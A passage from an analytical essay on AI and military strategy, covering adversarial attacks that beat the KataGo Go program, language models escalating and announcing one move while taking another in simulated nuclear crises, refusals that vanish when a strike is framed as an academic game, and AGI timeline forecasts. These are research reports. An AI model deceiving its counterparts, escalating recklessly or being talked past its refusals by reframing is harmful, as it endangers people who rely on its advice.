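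Diplomacy is harder to learn by self-play. Copies of one program may settle on signals and expectations that people don't share, so Meta also trained Cicero on messages from about 40,000 games between people. No one has a comparable collection of records of secret talks between governments. Cicero's result is also weaker than the others, because finishing in the top 10 per cent of a league is well short of beating the best negotiators.

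All these games have fixed rules, a complete list of legal moves and an agreed way to decide the winner. In a war, by contrast, a government can cut off the enemy's electricity, persuade another country to join in, or decide halfway through that its goal isn't worth the losses. That last decision may matter more than any move on the battlefield.

### The Go program with a blind spot

In theory, a program that learns by playing itself should approach a style with no weakness, like that of the player who bluffs exactly a quarter of the time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether KataGo, the strongest public Go program, had done so. They trained an attacking program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could get KataGo's response to any position but had no access to its internal numbers.

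The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the whole ring. KataGo failed to recognise the danger in time. The new attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Training the new attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

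The attacker loses to amateur Go players, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and can use it to beat KataGo unaided.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the ring attack. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computation that the defence had used, it won 92 per cent of its games. For the second, they trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of its games against it when the defender searched 512 positions a move. The third defence was a Go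 program built on a different type of neural network, which was also vulnerable to the attack.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it had time to search deeply, but none taught it what a ring is, which amateurs learn easily.

An enemy in war has good reason to look for such a gap but usually has less access than these researchers, who could play against an unchanging program as often as they liked. An army can keep its software secret and change it often. However, the ring attack also beat other strong Go programs that the attacker had not trained against. An enemy might therefore practise on a public model, or on software from a captured drone, and find a trick that works on the real system.

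This makes average performance a poor guide. Suppose a program wins 99 per cent of battles against an enemy who doesn't know its weakness and 3 per cent against one who does, while a human commander wins 60 per cent either way. If the chance that the enemy knows is *q*, the program wins

0.99 − 0.96*q*

of its battles, which is worse than the commander once *q* exceeds about 41 per cent. After the enemy has found the trick, *q* stays close to 100 per cent until engineers repair the program, and the Go experiments suggest that a repair may not last. Commanders have weaknesses too, but an officer who has lost to a trick will usually watch for it next time.

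### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Language models can handle situations described in words, so researchers can test them on crises that involve allies, reputations and lies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

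On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 options, which they saw as descriptions without numbers:

| Type of action | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | 8 | A symbolic gesture, a withdrawal, complete surrender |
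| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Sanctions, border raids, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear warnings and first use | 5 | Moving weapons forward, a test, one strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign and ultimatums | 4 | Several strikes, a threat to destroy cities |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | An attack on the capital and other cities |

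The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action learned that this was an accident.

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of 21. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) also describes this figure as nuclear use, but *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from Payne's university, King's College London, describes it as threats. The confusion arises because the paper counts every action ranked at or above the first strike as use, although two of those actions are only threats. Payne mentions three cases of such threats before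 anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if each came from a different game with no later strike, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, would still include actual use.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side believed the other was about to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

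Deadlines changed the results. In games that could run for 40 turns, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight and crossed the paper's threshold for nuclear use in all eight. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious.

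### Deception and threats

Payne measured deception by comparing what each model announced with what it did. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

The models often said such gaps were deliberate. Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." But Payne's instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model in that role was partly doing as instructed. The paper is also inconsistent about when the opponent saw an announcement. One passage implies that the opponent could consider it before acting, but according to another it became visible only on the next turn.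 If the second passage is right, an announcement could affect a reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied.

Of 285 threats in the form "if you do this, we will do that", 77 (27 per cent) were followed by a milder action from the opponent on the next turn. Payne treats this as a failure of deterrence, but judging that also requires the rate at which opponents backed down when nobody had threatened them. The threats helped if that rate was below 27 per cent and made matters worse if it was above.

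The rules explain much of the aggression. Escalating gained territory, territory won games, and in the first-strike scenario the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model because of its restraint, so a player trying to win had good reason to escalate. The scoring doesn't explain as well why no model made even a symbolic concession, since that would have set a model back hardly more than returning to the starting positions.

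Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that training data contributed to the models' failure to de-escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different books.

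### Other escalation experiments

Earlier experiments also found that language models escalate, though less dramatically. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models ran invented countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models.

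The largest test had models make single decisions instead of playing whole games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the danger. They put each version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

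Two per cent of answers and 95 per cent of games are closer than they look, because each of Payne's games included about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent.

The repeated decisions therefore account for up to about half of Payne's figure. The rest presumably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way each side's escalation provoked the other's.

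The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. All five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since the countries have different doctrines.

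Wording can even determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine in the study took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues add that some of the models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

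### People in the same crisis

Payne's study had no human players, so its win rates only compare the models with one another. Two other studies gave people and models the same scenario.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or research and split them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president about a confrontation between a carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams facing the same crisis. Of the 21 possible actions over two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the people did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

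The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more inclined to let a new AI weapon pick targets. The models were poor at imitating a team. Their simulated discussions kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A military staff would therefore learn little from such a simulation about how a particular opponent would act.

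Newer models still differ from people, especially as a crisis develops. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American business students in four exercises, including a dispute over Greenland and a crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, a model picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. That is about what choosing at random would have produced (17 to 33 per cent), since each decision had three to six options.

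Neither study shows that the people were right, because Lamparth and colleagues designed their crisis to have no best action, and the students in the other study were not experts. When a model's choice differs from people's, it may be worse, or it may reflect something they missed.

### Forecasting contests

Anticipating events is a part of strategy that researchers can score. A forecaster might give the probability that two countries will sign a ceasefire by June, and in June researchers can check whether they signed. Researchers can also ask enough questions to separate skill from luck. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) notes that a tournament funded by the US government from 2010 had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions.

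A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Because the gap is squared, overconfidence raises the score sharply.

Expert human forecasters were ahead of AI systems in 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests with cash prizes that compare AI systems with people (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Its report on the first quarter of 2025 is titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" (cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026). In an open Metaculus contest that summer, however, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth, ahead of most human entrants.

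On another test, ForecastBench, language models have been catching up with expert forecasters. They were far behind when it began in 2024, according to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026). In October 2025 the institute that runs the test gave superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, a score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better). These are roughly the scores of someone who is 91 per cent sure and right 91 per cent of the time, and someone for whom both figures are 89 per cent. The institute projected that models would draw level around November 2026, with a plausible range from the end of 2025 to the start of 2028. Models have improved so much since these tests that the experts' lead in 2025 is weak evidence that experts are still ahead.

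Fair contests use questions about the future, because a model's training data may contain the answers to questions about the past. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* reports that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know what happened does not solve this problem.

A model that forecast better than every expert would not necessarily be a better strategist. Forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, while a strategist has to know what would happen under each available choice. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that an enemy will withdraw under a blockade and a 10 per cent chance without one. The government either imposes the blockade or doesn't, so only one of the forecasts can be scored, but the decision depends on the difference between them. Forecasting skill still helps, because someone who often mispredicts events is unlikely to judge correctly what would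 have happened under a different choice.

### Would a machine be more rational in a crisis?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational. A machine would not lose its temper during a long crisis. But they warn that a machine may miss things that people grasp intuitively, may inherit human biases from its training data, and may be open to manipulation, as the Go program KataGo was.

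Rationality also means pursuing a given goal well, and the goal can be wrong. Suppose a country is sure to lose a war tomorrow unless it gambles on a nuclear strike, which brings victory with probability *p* and a nuclear exchange otherwise. Score victory as 1, defeat as −1 and the exchange as −*L*. The gamble beats accepting defeat when

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > −1, or *p* > (*L* − 1)/(*L* + 1).

If an exchange is no worse than an ordinary defeat, *L* is 1, and any chance of victory justifies the strike. If it is a thousand times worse, the chance of victory has to exceed 99.8 per cent. Payne's deadline games awarded victory to whoever held more territory, regardless of what had happened to the cities, so they set *L* close to 1. GPT-5.2's judgement that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but preferable to "certain strategic defeat" was correct for that game. Choosing *L* for a real country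 is a value judgement, like the officer's choice of *c* for the trucks.

Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Emery on early American attempts to replace human players in war games with computers. Play became more "rational", and the computers used nuclear weapons more often.

A common objection to all these experiments is that nothing was at stake. In Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), the nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Payne thinks that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models don't feel fear.

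The objection applies more strongly to experiments on people. An expert in a war game knows that no one will die, and might be far more careful, or far more frightened, in a real crisis. A model advising a real government would still have nothing to lose and be answering a written prompt, as in the experiment. Simulations may therefore predict a model's real behaviour better than an expert's. The main doubt is whether the real prompt would resemble the simulated one, since scoring, deadlines and wording changed the answers so much.

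The human record is not conclusive either. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that leaders are more careful than the models in Payne's games. But leaders have faced few crises in which they might have used one, and a short perfect record proves little about either people or machines. If leaders had gone through ten such crises without using nuclear weapons, the risk in each could still have been as high as about 26 per cent.

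For now, machines are more likely to advise than to decide. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI will matter mainly by changing how people think about escalation. Machines have proved better than people at games with fixed rules and an agreed winner, including games of bluff. No published experiment has shown whether machines or experts choose better strategies in a war or a crisis. A staff that uses a model anyway can at least ask it the same question several times, in different words, and distrust the advice if the answers differ.

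## Estimates of when machines will reach human-level intelligence

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note on drones, reports that estimates of when artificial intelligence would arrive varied, but that the consensus was more than 5 and less than 15 years, "with some outliers far later than this". According to the note, a drone that chose its own targets would probably need AI, because the law of war requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain, which both take judgement. The note adds that until AI arrived, people would probably have to intervene at key stages of any mission that delivered weapons, apart from a few niche tasks.

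The ministry issued the note on 30 March 2011, so the window ran from 2016 to March 2026. Whether the consensus was right is hard to tell, because the note defined AI only by contrasting it with "complex and clever automated systems". The language models of 2026 write software, draft plans and prove theorems, which most readers in 2011 would probably have called AI. But no published test shows that a machine can weigh civilian harm against military gain as well as an officer can, which was the note's intended use for AI.

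The note's prediction about object recognition is narrower and easier to check. The note predicted that software would recognise difficult objects, such as one person in a crowd, within roughly ten years, and that civilian markets would drive the work. Face-recognition software could do this by 2020, and civilian companies had built much of it. Recognition on the battlefield has proved harder, since trained analysts still outperformed Maven in the Pentagon's figures from 2024. People still take part in most attacks, as the note predicted, but this is partly because governments require it, so it doesn't show whether AI has arrived.

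### The range of dates

Military writers have mostly taken their dates from others. Van Joolen relied on estimates of the brain's computing power like Moravec's, and the ministry reported a consensus without saying whose it was. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, published in the American journal Joint Force Quarterly, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as intelligence equal to that of human beings. They gave no date for it and said it might never arrive. By November 2026 the defence press was reporting much earlier dates. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One that experts thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive as soon as 2027.

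The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which has run four since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The newest is reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Its respondents answered in 2024, before most of the progress described below, and AI Impacts was still promising the results soon in its *FAQ* in October 2025.

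Forecasting panels are quicker. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports what a standing panel thought in April and May 2026. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group in California, summarises an earlier round of forecasts that anyone could enter. Members of the same group wrote the best-known scenario of rapid progress, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

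Company leaders usually give earlier dates than the panels. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. An investor's annual *State of AI Report* made the shortest prediction, "AGI 2027", according to the Korean writer Lee (*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress, debated Daniel Kokotajlo on a podcast that Patel published in late November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new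 tools slowly.

A few people think machines have already reached human level. The ministry's note mentions an argument that AI had arrived by 2011 but was not widely recognized because it differed from human intelligence. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a fuller case in 2023, arguing that language models were already general, despite their many mistakes, because a single model could handle many subjects, languages and kinds of task.

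| Who | When made | What they predicted | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | Machines match people at everything | About 2050 | Hardware trend |
| Ministry of Defence | 2011 | "Artificial intelligence" | 2016 to 2026 | Reported consensus |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2047 | Survey |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2116 | Survey |
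| Bengio | 2023 | Superhuman intelligence | 2028 to 2043 (95% confidence) | Own judgement |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | 2023 | General intelligence | Already reached | Argument from definition |
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any one person | End of 2025 | Own judgement |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Own judgement |
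| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the likeliest year, median somewhat later | Trends, war games and judgement |
| AI Futures Project | For 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 | Median of forecasts |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Large economic effects | Decades away | History of technology |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 | Median of panel |
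| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Median of panel |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI" | 2027 | Own judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | 2027 | Several extrapolations |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation of work | 2040 | Own judgement |

The final dates have passed for only two of the predictions, Musk's and the ministry's. Musk's prediction did not come true. In mid-January 2026, the best model that testers had measured could finish about half of the software tasks that take an engineer five hours.

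### Extending a trend

Moravec extended the trend in computing power per dollar, a method that gives only a date when hardware will match the computing power of the human brain. Eshelman and Derrick also assumed that chips would keep improving exponentially, at least in the near term, but did not use this assumption to estimate a date.

A newer method measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a group that tests AI models, collects software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and records how often a model completes tasks of each length. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is called its 50 per cent time horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated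 a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

Suppose someone wants to know when a model will complete half of the software tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by

2,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 167 times,

which is about 7.4 doublings. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, 7.4 doublings take 52 months, and counting from February 2026 gives the middle of 2030. A doubling time of four months would bring the date forward to 2028, and one of twelve months would delay it to 2033.

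The starting point is uncertain too. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 7 months | 2031 | 2030 | 2028 |
| 12 months | 2034 | 2033 | 2031 |

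It is unclear from past data which row to use. Besides the seven-month figure, Amadori and colleagues report that AI went from 30-second tasks in March 2023 to 15-minute tasks in February 2025. That is 30-fold growth in 23 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months. A trend line fitted to those two years alone would reach the year-long task in late 2028.

A stricter standard of success also makes the date later. In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 9.3 more doublings, which would happen by autumn 2031 if the horizon doubled every seven months. Even then, a model would fail at one in five tasks of that length, which is far too often for a weapon.

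None of these dates is an estimate of when machines will reach human-level intelligence. METR tests models on software tasks with checkable results, and a model that can finish a year-long programming project may still be poor at questioning a prisoner or guessing what a rival government will tolerate.

### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Surveys ask researchers about human-level performance directly, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

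The 2116 estimate for machines doing every occupation is 69 years later than the 2047 estimate for every task. It should be no later, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps researchers think of AI benchmarks when they read "every task" and of surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation". Whatever the reason, quoting 2047 without 2116 leaves out half the result.

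AI Impacts also varied how it asked for a date. It asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching human-level intelligence, and others for the chance by a fixed year. Answers to the second question tend to imply later dates, though both questions are meant to measure the same belief. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that people who choose to work on AI are unusually optimistic about it.

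Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' estimate of when machines will be able to do every task also moved 13 years earlier, and their estimate for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Researchers are unlikely to have learned enough in fourteen months to justify a 48-year change, so at least one of the two estimates for occupations must have been little more than a guess.

Survey analysts then have to combine thousands of answers into one estimate. If three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 2, 10 and 90 per cent, the mean is 34 per cent and the median is 10 per cent. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of switching to medians as high, but its author had very little confidence that medians were better. The author was much more confident that reports should show how widely the answers range.

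### Panels and conditional dates

Panels also combine individual forecasts, but they ask the same people repeatedly, so researchers can track how opinions change and score forecasts whose dates have passed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For this panel, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

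The experts' median date of 2050 is easy to misread. The institute asked for the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year if that happened. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent. If AGI does come before 2100, there is a 50 per cent chance of it by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent.

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the date for even odds overall would be in the late 2050s. They also put it at 25 per cent by 2039, which means an overall chance of about one in five that AGI arrives within 13 years.

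### What counts as human level

Many of the forecasts in the table are for different kinds of machine. AI Impacts includes physical work, so a machine that could write novels but not repair a roof would not qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical work and requires a machine to do only nine-tenths of the rest. Lifland and colleagues forecast a much narrower system, a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Such a system could arrive in 2027 and still be worse than a sergeant at judging whether a street is safe.

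They separately forecast a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is either closer to what most people mean by human level or well past it.

Different definitions explain only some of the spread in estimates, because groups of experts can also differ in other ways. The institute's standard looks easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task", since it excludes physical work, yet the institute's experts gave a slightly later date.

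The prediction "AGI 2027" does not define AGI, so a reader in late 2027 could count it as a success or a failure using the same evidence. Lee asks how anyone will score it a year from now, and points out that the same report graded its ten predictions for the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong. The claim that AGI is already here has the same weakness. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023 if "general" means able to attempt almost any written task, but not if it means doing nearly all of them as well as people.

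### Whether AI will speed up its own development

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more about what happens once AI does AI research than about today's AI. Even if the world's stock of chips and data stayed fixed, better AI would find ways to use it more efficiently, producing still better AI that would find more ways. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will probably turn a few months of work into many years' worth of progress. Erdil puts the chance of that at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, because there is too little evidence that the improvements would continue for long.

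The example of the year-long software task shows how much depends on this. With a constant doubling time of seven months, the date was mid-2030. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the same 7.4 doublings take 38 months, and the date becomes spring 2029. If each takes 10 per cent longer, because easy improvements have run out, the date is early 2032. The accelerating case also has a strange property. The total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

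7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months,

so the horizon would become infinite before the end of 2031. Something would have to slow the process before then, and forecasters disagree about when.

Physical work is one possible limit on how fast AI can improve itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AI can speed up tasks such as manufacturing better chips only up to a point, and that this will dampen the self-improvement loop. The paper also calls the loop's dynamics "poorly understood", which fairly describes the evidence on both sides.

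In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7, which is about 2 to the power 0.8. In even their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent.

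They then used several methods to estimate the date of the superhuman researcher, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. These results agree well, but many of the methods rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work, so an error in either would shift several results together. The group's view also changed within the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and by July they had raised this to 75 per cent. In November they judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The measures differ, so the findings can all be true, but someone planning around the February result would have been surprised in November.

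In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing it if necessary.

### Who is asked, and who has been right

People who work at AI companies expect faster progress than other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic staff and American adults expect. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. The staff see new models first and write software, which AI does unusually well. They also chose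 to join the company and gain if it succeeds, so their confidence could reflect knowledge, self-interest or both.

Recent results favour the people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

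The institute's panel shows the same pattern. In April and May 2026 its experts predicted that the best 80 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. METR published the Mythos result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The survey's superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, and its experts by 2030.

However, a good forecasting record over 18 months is limited evidence that a forecast for 2040 will be accurate. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well until progress slows, and we cannot tell from the scores when that will happen.

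### Famous proofs and folded laundry

Mathematics surprised the experts most. In 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median answer of 60 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. If the chance is the same every year, 60 per cent over 15 years means about 6 per cent a year.

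On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was also found with AI.

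In these results, machines solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Yet in late November, Erdil's predictions for 2027 included robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop, implying that AI could not yet do these things. This fits Moravec's expectation that machines would master theorem-proving long before hand-eye coordination.

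Machines are suited to writing proofs and finding flaws in code because a computer can check each attempt. The agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. An officer deciding whether a crowd is a protest or an ambush cannot make thousands of attempts and keep the right one.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major mathematical problems, but argued that solutions matter mainly as a sign of understanding. A forecaster therefore has to say which part of a profession machines will take over, as well as when.

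### Tasks that need only a narrow system

Most of these disputes do not matter for a gun that shoots down missiles. The Phalanx has worked without human-level intelligence since 1980, and a better one will not need it either. The ministry made a similar distinction in 2011. It thought a drone could probably already operate with some autonomy against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, and that only harder cases, such as cities and busy coasts, would depend on the arrival of AI.

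For a system that has to recognise vehicles, the useful forecast is of its error rate, which does not depend on how AGI is defined or how surveys are worded. Suppose the system misidentifies 10 per cent of vehicles at the end of 2026 and a navy will accept 0.1 per cent. The error rate has to fall a hundredfold, or halve 6.6 times, which takes until mid-2033 if it halves every year and until 2040 if it halves every two years. Nobody in the table has estimated how fast the error rate will fall, but a navy can measure this by testing each new version on the same images, including some of disguised vehicles.

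The dispute about AI research matters here too, though less than it does for general intelligence. Automated researchers could write and retrain recognition software much faster, but they could not speed up sea trials as much, or obtain pictures of a decoy that the enemy has not yet used. If those steps take most of the time, faster programming would help only a little. For example, if a project needs one year of programming and four of trials and installation, programming ten times faster would cut the total from five years to just over four.

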